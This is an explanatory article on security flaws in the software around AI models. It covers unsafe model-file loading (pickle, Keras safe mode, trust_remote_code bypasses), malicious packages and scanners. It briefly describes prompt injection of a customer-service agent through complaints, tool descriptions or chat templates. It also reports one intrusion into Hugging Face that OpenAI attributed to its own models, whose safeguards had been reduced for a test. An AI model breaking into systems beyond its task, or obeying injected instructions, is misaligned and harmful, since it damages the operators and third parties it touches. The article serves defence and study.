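# Attacks on AI frameworks and middleware: software, firmware and hardware

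## The layers of an AI system and the ways they can be compromised

Attacks on AI frameworks and middleware target the software and hardware that surround a trained model. The model is mostly a large file of numbers. It needs other programs to load the file, do the arithmetic, carry messages in and out and fetch data, and those programs need an operating system, device drivers and processors. The company that deploys the model usually writes very little of this software. It downloads most of it from public sites and buys or rents the hardware, so its security depends on outside developers, most of whom it doesn't know.

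A machine-learning framework is a library for building, training and running models, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or Keras. AI middleware is the software between an application and a model: inference engines, gateways, agent frameworks and tool connectors, all introduced in the example below. The word "middleware" has no settled meaning in this field. In *Towards a Middleware for Large Language Models*, Guran, Knauf and colleagues (2024) used it for a whole architecture with which companies could host language models themselves, and they expected the models to take over some of the middleware's traditional work. In *What is an AI gateway?*, Chrystal China of IBM applies it to the gateway alone.

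A networked AI system is a set of models, agents and services that exchange messages. An agent is a model that acts through software tools. *Networked AI* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for a population of varied agents that keep learning from their interactions while a regulating layer keeps the system stable. The "multi-agent system" defined in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what companies run today. It consists of two or more autonomous agents that communicate directly or by changing a shared environment. The paper calls security in such systems non-compositional, because agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. Conventional software has the same problem, since two sound programs can make wrong assumptions about each other.

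Every message and every installed part adds to the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can feed input to a system or alter its parts. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, describe the risks to this software as "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence". Their first example is a model server that its operator has left without a login, which lets a stranger use the expensive processors, copy the model or tamper with it.

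### One request through a customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent on its own servers. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, asks for a refund and attaches a photo. The shop's programmers wrote the chat page and the instructions that tell the model how to behave, but other people made nearly everything underneath.

The message first reaches the agent framework, a library that lets a model plan steps, call tools and pass work to other models. A start-up or a group of volunteers typically wrote it. The framework combines the shop's instructions, the customer's message and whatever the tools return into the text the model will see. To look up the order, it uses a tool connector that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The connector may have a different author. The framework can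 read the conversation and the order records, and it can do anything its tools can do, which in this shop includes paying refunds. Yang and colleagues point out that the model takes in each tool's description as trusted context, so the connector's author can steer the model with a malicious description.

The next layer is the AI gateway, a proxy that holds the keys to several model providers and routes requests to them. The shop's gateway sends routine questions to a model in the shop's own server room and difficult ones to a commercial provider. According to *Production rollout*, from the widely used open-source gateway LiteLLM, the gateway's database stores the keys it issues to users, the registries of tools and agents, and the budgets; LiteLLM encrypts the stored credentials with a secret "salt key" that the operator sets before adding the first model. LiteLLM can also act as a proxy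 for its users' MCP tools and agents, with the same keys and spending records. An intruder who controls the shop's gateway can read and rewrite every prompt and answer that passes through it, and can spend the shop's money with every provider.

For the lamp, the gateway picks the shop's own model and sends the request to an inference engine, a server program that loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests. The shop uses vLLM, an open-source engine with many outside contributors. The engine can read the model and every prompt it receives, and can change any answer. When a model needs several machines, copies of the engine communicate over additional network ports, which operators should open only to trusted hosts, according to the vLLM documentation.

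The engine has loaded a model file. A laboratory trained the model and published it for download, but the shop may have taken a copy that a stranger converted or retrained. The numbers in the file shape every answer. The file should do nothing else, but some formats rely on pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, which can run code while a program reads the file. That code can do whatever the engine can do.

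The engine calls a machine-learning framework, in this case PyTorch, to do the arithmetic. Meta's engineers started PyTorch, and a large community now develops it. PyTorch and the engine bring in many smaller packages, including the decoder that opens the customer's photo. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz explain in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* that a Python program and all the packages it imports share one memory space, so any package can read and modify the variables of any other. A package that draws progress bars therefore has the same access to prompts, model weights and answers as the engine.

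All of this runs inside a container, a bundle of a program and its libraries that the operating system isolates from other programs. The shop built its container on a base image from a Linux distributor or a GPU manufacturer. Code inside the container can reach only the files and network connections the operator has granted. But the software that starts the container and the operating-system kernel beneath it can read and change everything inside. Containers on one machine normally share that kernel, so a flaw in it can give an attacker access to all of them.

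The driver connects the kernel to the GPU, the processor that does the model's arithmetic. The GPU's manufacturer writes the driver, and part of it runs with the kernel's privileges. Firmware, the software stored on the devices, is the layer below the driver and comes from the makers of the GPU, the network card and the server board. It starts before the operating system and can alter the information the operating system receives. Many server boards also carry a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that can control the server even when the server is switched off. The GPU is the lowest layer, and its memory holds the model's weights and the customer's conversation while it computes the reply about the lamp.

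The lower layers of this stack have more control over the machine and are harder for the shop to inspect. Attacks on the higher layers can also be dangerous. The gateway near the top holds credentials for outside services that an intruder in the GPU's firmware would have to work to find, and the refund tool can lose the shop money even when nothing below it is faulty.

Researchers divide this stack in different ways. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent system into seven layers, from the foundation model up to governance, and explicitly excludes the physical security of hardware. Yang and colleagues use four layers, the lowest of which, "infrastructure", consists of programs such as inference engines and workflow tools. Neither division therefore helps much with the bottom third of the shop's stack. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial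 intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from eight national cyber agencies, does cover that part. It treats most hardware risks as common to any computer system, but adds that the drivers and firmware of AI accelerators enlarge the attack surface.

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that should not automatically trust each other. Trust boundaries separate the customer's browser from the shop, the downloaded model file from the engine that opens it, and the container from the kernel. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that designers should also put one around the model, treating it as an untrusted component and enforcing security rules in the surrounding system. In the shop, that would mean enforcing the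 refund limit in the refund tool's code rather than relying only on the model's instructions.

### Three routes of compromise

An attacker can get into this stack by exploiting an accidental flaw, altering a component before the organization receives it, or misusing a legitimate feature. These methods require different remedies.

Accidental flaws are the most familiar route. NVD's *CVE-2026-48746*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one in vLLM. From version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, a caller could use the engine without the key its operator had set, because Starlette, a web library, relied on a class of Python web servers that had a weakness. In the shop, an intruder who could reach the engine's port could have queried the model directly, bypassing the gateway's budgets and logs. A more serious outcome is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs chosen commands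 on a machine over a network. Operators can remedy either kind of flaw by installing the new version once the vendor has fixed it.

Three public systems help operators decide what to fix first. A CVE number publicly identifies a known vulnerability, and CVSS is the usual score of its severity, from 0 to 10. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws that attackers are confirmed to be using. The CVSS score alone can mislead. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), an advisory on another vLLM flaw, is titled "Data exposure" and has a high score of 7.5, but the score's components rate the effect on confidentiality as none and on availability as high. An operator who reads only the title and overall score would expect a leak rather than an outage.

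A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through a component obtained from someone else. In the simplest form, the component is altered before delivery. NCSC New Zealand describes a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, and users who installed it unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware as well. Victims of such an attack may have requested the right package from its usual source. The compromised version may not have a CVE number yet, and prompt updating, the remedy for accidental flaws, can install it. Defenders therefore have to check where a component came from and limit what it can reach once installed.

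In the third route, the attacker uses a feature that works as intended. Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular library for loading models, has an option called `trust_remote_code` that lets it fetch and run code hosted alongside a model by its publisher. Some architectures need this. Gao and colleagues report that developers often hard-code the option as on, which lets whoever controls the model's page run code on the developer's machine. Another example is PyTorch's module for spreading work across machines. The vLLM documentation warns that any use of it "should be considered insecure by default" and that PyTorch's developers know this and intend it, so the operator has to protect it with a firewall. The shop's agent also depends on such a feature, because it must read what customers write. A customer can hide instructions to the model in a complaint about a lamp, an attack known as prompt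 injection. A patch cannot remove the feature without removing the service, so the operator has to restrict who can supply input and what that input can cause.

Real cases can combine these routes. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* concerns a vLLM channel for passing working data between machines. The channel deserialized the bytes it received, turning them back into program objects, and malicious bytes could give the sender control of the server. vLLM's developers intended the channel to be reachable only from a private network, and the operator could specify the private address. But PyTorch by default listened on every network interface, regardless of that address. Although this exposure was accidental, deserialization was a design choice, and it remains unsafe with untrusted senders even after the address is corrected.

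### Early research on flaws in machine-learning software

In the mid-2010s, most research on attacks against machine learning dealt with the algorithms. Researchers crafted inputs that made a correctly written program give a wrong answer, or poisoned the data it learned from. A group at the University of Maryland looked at the program code instead. Suciu presented *Summoning Demons* (2016) at a workshop, and the paper, by Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017), appeared the following January.

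The group adapted fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of mutated inputs and records which ones crash it. Ordinary fuzzing misses errors that don't cause a crash, so they hid crashes in the image-reading code of OpenCV, a computer-vision library, and made the program crash deliberately whenever its face detector found no face. Starting from a portrait, the fuzzer then searched for changes that stopped the detector from finding the face. After 10.1 million variations, it produced a valid JPEG that showed the person clearly in Google Photos, but OpenCV rendered it wrongly and found no face. The attack exploited a rendering bug and required no knowledge of the trained model.

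Stevens and colleagues found seven bugs and could exploit six of them. Three were in OpenCV, two in Malheur (a program that groups malware samples), one in the Scikit-learn library and one in libarchive, which Malheur used to unpack files. One Malheur bug let a single malicious file alter the program's in-memory record of other people's samples. Earlier attacks on learning algorithms could not do this, though the demonstration ran with a standard memory protection switched off. Three bugs received CVE numbers, all for crashes or code execution. The bugs that only made a model's output wrong received none, and maintainers marked many of them "WONTFIX". This left a gap in the public record that matters for AI in particular, because an attacker may want the model to give a wrong answer.

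Later in 2017 Xiao, Li and colleagues, in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, examined the frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, together with the packages they depend on. They described how an attacker could use malformed inputs, training data or models. Fifteen of the flaws they found had CVE numbers, and the paper lists all fifteen under dependencies, eleven of them under OpenCV. A bug in the numerical library NumPy could trap a program in an endless loop, and the group used a crafted sound file to hang a sample TensorFlow application that classified street noises. Memory errors in image handling were more serious. A length field in a malformed image could make OpenCV write past the end of a buffer. The group used such an image to obtain a remote shell, a command line on the victim's machine, through a sample program that came with Caffe.

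The customer's photo of the lamp takes the same path into the shop's server. Nobody had settled who was responsible for securing that path. Stevens and colleagues asked whether Malheur's maintainers should have to worry about bugs in libarchive, and whether OpenCV's maintainers should sacrifice speed to handle bad input that application developers had failed to filter.

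## Model files that run code when they are loaded

The shop's engine has to open a model file that somebody else made before it can answer any customers. The file stores the model's weights in arrays of numbers called tensors. A program also needs the model's architecture (which layers it has and how they connect), its settings, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes formats that carry everything needed to rebuild a model from formats that carry only the weights and leave the user to find the architecture elsewhere. Complete formats are more convenient, but researchers keep inventing architectures, and a format that can describe all of them is close to a programming language.

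### How a pickle file calls a function

Pickle is a very small programming language. Python programmers used it to save many kinds of objects long before PyTorch adopted it for models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a simple interpreter built into Python. The interpreter keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values from which it takes the most recent first.

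To load the file, a program passes its bytes to this interpreter, which carries out the instructions in order. Most instructions put plain values on the stack, such as numbers, text or lists. Some name a function or class, and the interpreter imports the Python module that holds it if necessary and puts the function or class on the stack. A later instruction calls it with arguments from the file, and the result becomes part of the object being built. All of these calls happen before the program receives the finished model.

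The calls have a legitimate purpose. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a tensor class that keeps its weights in a separate file. When Python saves such a tensor, it records the name of a function that reads the weights back in, and it calls that function when the file is loaded. The format doesn't limit which function the file can name, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands. The rest of the file can still produce a working model, so the victim notices nothing.

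Researchers have warned publicly since 2011 that loading a pickle file can run code. Malicious pickle models found on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, have collected details of the victim's system, stolen credentials and opened remote shells. Programs that accept pickle over a network connection have the same weakness.

### PyTorch's weights-only loading

One remedy is to limit which functions and types a file can use. In November 2022, PyTorch 1.13 introduced `weights_only`, an option that replaces the ordinary pickle interpreter with one that looks up only a small approved set from PyTorch. It became the default in version 2.6. PyTorch's documentation described the option as safe, and for more than two years nobody publicly showed otherwise.

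Ji'an Zhou and Lishuo Song of Alibaba Cloud then noticed that, even with the option switched on, the loading function also accepted TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model as a program. The restricted interpreter therefore covered only one of two ways to load a model. In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, Zhou and Song (2025) describe finding several flaws in the TorchScript engine and eventually achieving remote code execution. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the vulnerability a severity of 9.3 and lists version 2.6.0 as the fix.

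Other projects had relied on the broken option. vLLM's developers had turned on `weights_only` to fix an earlier vulnerability that let a malicious model run code on the server. According to Corgea's *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0*, that fix did not protect anyone running an older version of PyTorch. The shop could therefore have installed the corrected vLLM promptly and still been exposed.

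Later findings involved memory flaws and did not need a forbidden function. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the restricted interpreter in versions before 2.10.0 applied an instruction meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object, which corrupted the program's memory. A file could also declare more numbers than it contained. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, explains that PyTorch then set aside a small area of memory but created a tensor that could read and write far beyond it. Cherny's company, Cato Networks, reported this in December 2025, and PyTorch's security team closed the report a month later as out of scope. The OSV record, which credits Zhou, lists what looks like the same defect as fixed, so version 2.10.0 probably fixes Cherny's flaw too, although Cherny names no fixed version. Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's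 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?*, a newsletter item, reports a demonstration at Black Hat Asia 2026 in which TorchScript files again reached a memory flaw despite the option, this time on a live installation of the search software OpenSearch. The item gives no PyTorch version, so it is hard to tell whether this flaw was new.

The option also rejects many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model used a function outside PyTorch's approved set. Users had downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, responded by turning the option off in their own loading function, so flair users get unrestricted pickle loading by default.

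Some libraries still open checkpoints (saved states of a model) unsafely. *Getting Remote Code Execution in NVIDIA Merlin* (Girnus, 2025) describes a pickle flaw in a recommendation library that could give an attacker full administrative rights. The Zero Day Initiative, the bug-hunting programme behind that report, published two more cases in July 2026, fifteen years after the danger became public knowledge: *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) and *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026).

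### Keras safe mode

The Keras file format was meant to avoid pickle. A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive whose central part describes the model in JSON, a text format for structured data that contains no instructions. But a developer can use a "Lambda layer" to put any Python expression into a model, and Keras stores that expression as compiled Python code. Safe mode, added in version 2.13 and on by default, blocks such layers from loading.

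But Keras also reads the names of layers from the JSON and imports the matching Python code, much as the pickle interpreter does. Digregorio and colleagues found that a file could name an ordinary Python function instead of a layer, including a function that starts other programs. Keras barely checked the name and called the function while assembling the model. This vulnerability, CVE-2025-1550, was the first CVE against safe mode. Keras 3.9 fixed it by importing only from a list of trusted modules, most of them its own.

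Keras's own modules contained functions useful to an attacker. The group's next file used one of them to switch off safe mode and then had Keras load a model without it. This led to two CVE numbers, CVE-2025-9906 for disabling safe mode and CVE-2025-8747 for downloading arbitrary files, which a researcher at the software company JFrog had found independently. Keras's developers tightened the rules again, requiring imported objects to belong to a class meant for saved models and blocking several utilities by name.

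The third flaw (CVE-2025-9905) took no ingenuity to exploit, because Keras silently ignored the safe mode setting when a user loaded a model in the older HDF5 format. Google's open-source security team, which handles reports for Keras, marked the flaw "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. In an exchange about the Keras reports, the team wrote that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". Keras's maintainers nevertheless fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3 by extending safe mode to the old format.

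The security team's view fits the record better. Each repair narrowed the set of names a file could use, but Keras still has to turn names into working code, and somebody has to judge in advance which code is harmless. Skops, a format for models made with the library scikit-learn, had a similar problem. It shows users the types of object in a file, and they must approve any that aren't trusted by default. Digregorio and colleagues found that the approval and loading steps read different fields of the file, so a user could approve something harmless while Skops loaded something else. Skops 0.12.0 fixed this.

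Names like "safe mode" also affect what people are willing to load. In a survey, Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 people with experience of sharing models the same Keras code with safe mode off and on. With it on, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number who worried about arbitrary code execution fell from 44 to 8. The group recruited respondents through social media and personal contacts, so the figures don't describe practitioners in general, but the difference is large.

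### The trust_remote_code switch

Transformers should refuse to load any model that needs its publisher's code while `trust_remote_code` is off, which is the default. Many companies forbid their staff to turn it on.

That rule achieves little if another library has already turned on `trust_remote_code`. Cherny found that several importers in NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for building language models, did this (CVE-2025-33236), so anyone who used them to import a Hugging Face model ran whatever Python code came with it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241*, a flaw in Transformers 5.2.0 let the publisher of a LightGlue model turn the setting on for the user. The loading code read the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's own configuration file and used it for the components inside the model.

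Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw with a wider reach, CVE-2026-4372. When Transformers read a model's configuration file, it copied every field into its internal settings, including private ones that publishers weren't supposed to set. One private setting selects the code that computes attention, the operation by which a language model relates words to each other. From version 4.56.0, released in August 2025, that setting could hold the address of a Hugging Face repository. If it did, Transformers downloaded the Python package at that address and imported it, which ran its code, without checking `trust_remote_code`. The developers had made Transformers remove the private setting when saving a configuration, but not when reading one.

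Version 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026, ignores this private field and a similar one in downloaded files. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for any such package from outside Hugging Face's own collection. The second change is more robust because it applies no matter how an attacker supplies the address.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions of Transformers during the roughly six months before the repair. The attack also needed an optional package called `kernels`, which had about 1.7 million downloads in that period, or fewer than one for every hundred downloads of vulnerable Transformers. This suggests that the requirement reduced the risk considerably, although Pluto Security argues that it concentrated the risk on valuable GPU servers rather than reducing it. Neither figure counts machines, though, and automated systems download the same package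 repeatedly. Hugging Face shipped the repair ten days after the report but was slow to announce the vulnerability clearly. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" among routine corrections, and the CVE entry, rated 7.8 for severity in OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), appeared 81 days later, so operators who rely on CVE numbers to set priorities had nothing to act on until then.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and sound, has its own version of the switch. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traced several ways around it to a single design mistake. The library checked for custom code while downloading a repository, but decided which code to import in a later step. Any custom code that the check missed but the later step found would run without permission.

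In CVE-2026-44827, which has a severity of 8.8, the later step built a file name from an empty setting and imported the file with that name if the repository contained one. The check did not look for that name. In CVE-2026-45804, Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request and the remaining files in another, so a publisher who changed the repository between the two requests could pass the check with one version and deliver a different one. Zaban and Shani measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds. That was too short to reliably hit a chosen victim, but the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly make the change and quickly undo it, catching some fraction of new downloads. Three related flaws share the number CVE-2026-44513. In one, the check examined a different repository from the one that supplied the code. In the other two, loading a model from a local folder skipped the check.

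Diffusers 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where the library imports the code. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the release to May 1, about six weeks after Zaban and Shani's report. A related problem in Transformers affects people who have agreed to run a publisher's code. Some loading paths fetch the newest version of that code instead of the version the library first found. Transformers prints a warning but still runs the new code. Users can avoid this by pinning a revision, which means requesting one exact version of the model and its code.

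### Configuration files as programs

The Transformers flaw began in a configuration file, which most people would assume only lists settings. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found three more libraries in which such a file could run code: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's forecasting library Uni2TS, and FlexTok, an image library by researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL.

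All three libraries used Hydra, a tool maintained by Meta that builds Python objects from a written description containing the name of a class and the arguments to pass to it. The libraries' developers used Hydra to create parts of a model, and seem to have overlooked that it accepts the name of any function as well as any class. A publisher could name a function that executes text as Python code and supply the text, which would then run when somebody loaded the model. Uni2TS and FlexTok accept weights only in safetensors, a format designed so that loading it runs no code. The format worked as designed, but an attacker could put the malicious description in the settings stored next to the weights or, for FlexTok, in a field inside the safetensors file.

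Unit 42 notified the companies in April 2025. NVIDIA's fix in NeMo 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304) is more careful than most. NeMo first checks the requested name against a list of allowed packages, then imports the object and checks what it is and which module it comes from. The second check matters because Python modules often contain references to other modules, so a harmless-looking name can lead to a dangerous function. Salesforce (CVE-2026-22584) and the FlexTok researchers added lists of permitted modules or classes. Hydra's developers wrote a list of forbidden names, which Unit 42 considers easy to bypass and Hydra's documentation describes as incomplete.

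As of December 2025 Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws. In October it had counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face. Almost fifty of them used Hydra in some way, so there are probably more flaws of this type. Tools that convert models can have such flaws too. OSV's *CVE-2025-14926* describes a conversion script in Transformers that took a string from a checkpoint and executed it as Python.

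In July 2026, as Zaban and Shani recount, a malicious repository dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's own data-processing machines, and the intruder then collected credentials and entered several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, whose safeguards it had deliberately reduced for an evaluation. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models or datasets.

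### How many files are unsafe, and what scanners catch

Pickle files are common on Hugging Face, but known malicious ones are rare. Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 and identified model formats by file extension. About 44.9% of the repositories contained a pickle model. Repositories with only pickle models accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month. These figures measure exposure rather than attacks, since nearly all of the files are presumably harmless.

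Counts of malicious files vary widely with the definition. Digregorio and colleagues cite a project that monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91 malicious models. They also cite the security company Protect AI, which by April 2025 had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. A suspicious issue may be just an unusual function in an honest file, so Protect AI's figures don't count attacks.

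Most scanners search a file for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Kellas and colleagues tested four defences on 252 benign models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious models, some real and some synthetic. ModelScan, which Hugging Face uses, inspects a file without running it. ModelTracer loads the model and monitors what it does. The other two, PyTorch's weights-only loading and the group's own PickleBall, are restricted loaders, which call only approved functions.

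| Defence | Benign models flagged or blocked, of 252 | Malicious models missed, of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 16 (6.3%) | 9 (10.7%) |
| ModelTracer | 0 | 40 (47.6%) |
| Weights-only loading | 95 (37.7%) | 0 |
| PickleBall | 51 (20.2%) | 0 |

A false-positive rate of 6.3% is too high for a large hub. At the rates in the table, if a hub had 100,000 pickle models and 100 of them were malicious, ModelScan would flag about 89 of the malicious models and about 6,300 harmless ones, so most of its warnings would be false.

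The restricted loaders' blocking rates depend heavily on which models are tested. All 95 benign models that weights-only loading rejected came from four libraries: flair, the audio library PyAnnote, and two generations of the YOLO image-recognition software. Weights-only loading accepted every model from the other twelve libraries. That explains why its failure rate here is more than twice the 15.4% in the group's survey of popular repositories.

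PickleBall gives each library its own list of approved functions. It analyses the library's source code to work out which classes a harmless model could contain and which functions Python needs to rebuild them, then enforces the list during loading. If a file refers to anything outside the list, PickleBall inserts an empty placeholder and stops the program only if the program tries to use it. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcement added an average of 2.62% to loading time. PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 flair models, whereas weights-only loading had loaded none. It loaded only 15 of the 51 models from the newer YOLO library, largely because those files refer to the same class by inconsistent names. Kellas and colleagues also had to edit the source code of five of the sixteen libraries before the analysis would work. An attacker might still combine approved functions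 into something harmful, as happened with Keras, though they knew of no such attack on a restricted pickle loader.

Attackers can evade scanners. Kellas and colleagues made two malicious models that passed two leading scanners, and The Hacker News reported that JFrog's researchers had found ways to make Hugging Face's Picklescan present malicious files as safe. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their Keras and Skops attacks to the site without modifying them to evade scanners, several weeks after the flaws had become public. The site combines four scanners and displays the most severe verdict. It labelled the first Keras attack "Unsafe" because one of the four scanners flagged it. It put the same label on a Keras model with a harmless Lambda layer. Two malicious Skops files were labelled "Safe" because none of the scanners could read the format and the site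 treated a lack of findings as a good result. Of the 53 people in the group's survey, 39 said that a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable about loading a shared model.

PyTorch's security policy, reproduced in Debian's *SECURITY.md*, recommends running untrusted models in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine, to limit the damage when a malicious file gets through. The shop could follow this advice by first opening each new model on a machine with no customer data, provider keys or outgoing network connection. Malicious code could still run there, but there would be little for it to steal and no way to send it out.

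### What safetensors leaves open

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file contains the weights and one JSON object with descriptive data. The loader needs only the name, type, shape and position of each tensor. The format has no instruction for looking up or calling a function, so attackers can't run code this way. Independent auditors have examined the design. Safetensors is less flexible than pickle because its files can't store arbitrary Python objects or describe a new architecture.

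The architecture must therefore come from elsewhere. If Transformers already contains it, the user needs no code from the publisher. If not, the user must turn on `trust_remote_code` or install another library, and either can run code regardless of the format of the weights. Configuration files also remain a risk, as in the Uni2TS and FlexTok cases.

Chat models usually also come with a chat template, a short program in a template language that arranges the system's instructions and the user's messages into the text the model receives. Software that runs the template without a sandbox may let it execute other code. Even a perfect sandbox doesn't stop a malicious template from inserting a sentence into every conversation. In the shop, that sentence could instruct the model to approve refunds.

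The programs that read these files can also contain mistakes. Kellas and colleagues knew of no dangerous operations in safetensors or in GGUF, a fast-loading format used by the inference engine llama.cpp. But a parser must still handle false lengths and positions in a file, and errors of this kind affected PyTorch's weights-only loader and, years earlier, OpenCV. Unit 42 notes that JFrog's researchers found conventional flaws in applications that use the newer formats, such as file names that lead a program outside its intended folder.

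No file format can guarantee that a model's weights are harmless. Someone may have trained the model to give bad answers when the input contains a certain phrase, and loading it from a safetensors file leaves those weights unchanged.

Old pickle files also tend to remain in repositories. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories offering both pickle and safetensors files had 1.70 billion downloads a month. Some people who fine-tune recent models such as Llama 4 or Qwen 3 (train them further for a special purpose) publish the weights in safetensors but add a pickle file with their training settings. A user who wants the protection of safetensors has to make sure the program loads nothing else from the repository.

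### Look-alike and re-registered names

All of these attacks require the victim to choose the attacker's model, and a familiar name makes that more likely. Cherny illustrates the simplest trick with `meta-1lama`, which replaces the first "l" in `meta-llama` with the digit 1. An attacker can also publish a supposedly improved version of a well-known model. Hobbyists and small companies constantly publish such versions, so an unknown publisher doesn't look suspicious.

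In May 2026, a malicious repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to Pluto Security, which cites the security company HiddenLayer. Its program stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and server login keys. Victims had to start a script themselves, so the attack needed no flaw in any loader. The download count doesn't show how many people ran the script.

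An attacker can sometimes take over a model's real name. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, and programs often store that address and download whatever is there. If the owner deletes the account and the site lets somebody else register the name, the new owner can create a model at the old address. The shop's deployment script would then download a stranger's files even though the name is spelled correctly. Pinning a revision prevents this, because a revision's identifier depends on its content and the new owner can't reproduce it with different files. The script would instead fail with an error, which the shop could avoid by keeping its own copy of the model. A digital signature from the original publisher would also expose the substitution, provided the publisher signs its models and the shop checks the signatures.

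## Malicious packages and hijacked release pipelines

Python packages are supposed to contain code, unlike model files, which should contain only data. An attacker who gets the shop to install a malicious package therefore doesn't need a flaw in a loader to run code. If the package is installed in the shop's gateway, its code could read the keys to every model provider.

### From source code to an installed package

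Suppose the shop's gateway is LiteLLM. Its developers keep the source code on GitHub, where most open-source projects store their code and discuss changes. Anyone can propose a change, but only maintainers, who have permission to alter the project, can accept it. To release a new version, the maintainers start the build pipeline, an automated system that runs on a temporary machine. It tests the code, scans it for known flaws, packs it into a ZIP archive called a wheel and uploads the wheel to PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages.

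The pipeline has to authenticate to PyPI on the project's behalf. Many projects use an API token, a secret string that stays valid until somebody revokes it. With a newer method, Trusted Publishers, PyPI verifies the pipeline's identity and issues it a short-lived token. In either case, PyPI doesn't rebuild the uploaded wheel from source, so the wheel can contain code that never appeared on GitHub.

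At the shop, an installer such as pip or uv requests LiteLLM by name. Unless the shop has pinned a version, the installer takes the newest one the shop's settings allow. It does the same for every package LiteLLM depends on, then unpacks them all into a folder called site-packages.

An attacker can trick people into installing a malicious package by giving it a name easily confused with that of a real one. The attacker can also compromise a real project by stealing its publishing token, hijacking a maintainer's account or poisoning a tool that its release pipeline runs. A poisoned tool is especially useful because the pipeline often holds the publishing token while the tool is running. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that most malware on the index still arrives in new packages, often with misspelled names. Malware in an established package is more dangerous because it reaches people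 who installed the package they intended to, and any publishing tokens it steals from them let the attacker compromise more packages.

### Names that lead to the wrong package

PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and depends partly on outside researchers to find the malicious ones. The simplest trick is a misspelled name, but attackers can also exploit a correctly spelled one. In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly test builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own download site without registering the name on PyPI. An attacker registered it there, and pip preferred the PyPI copy, a kind of attack that security researchers call dependency confusion. People who used pip to install the nightly build for Linux between December 25 and 30 received a program that collected files from their home folders, including login keys for other servers. PyTorch's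 developers then renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

Coding models have since given attackers more names to use. These models sometimes import packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. Of the 2.23 million package references in that code, 19.7% were to packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

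An attacker needs a package name that models will invent again. The group took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and reran each one ten times. The models repeated 43% of the names in all ten runs and never repeated 39%. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably invent fewer names.

People install packages whose names were invented by language models. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, noticed that models recommended a package called `huggingface-cli`, which did not exist under that name. Lanyado registered an empty package with that name on PyPI, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. An Alibaba project included the invented name in its published installation instructions. A coding agent can check that a package exists before installing it, but this doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name.

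### Ultralytics, December 2024

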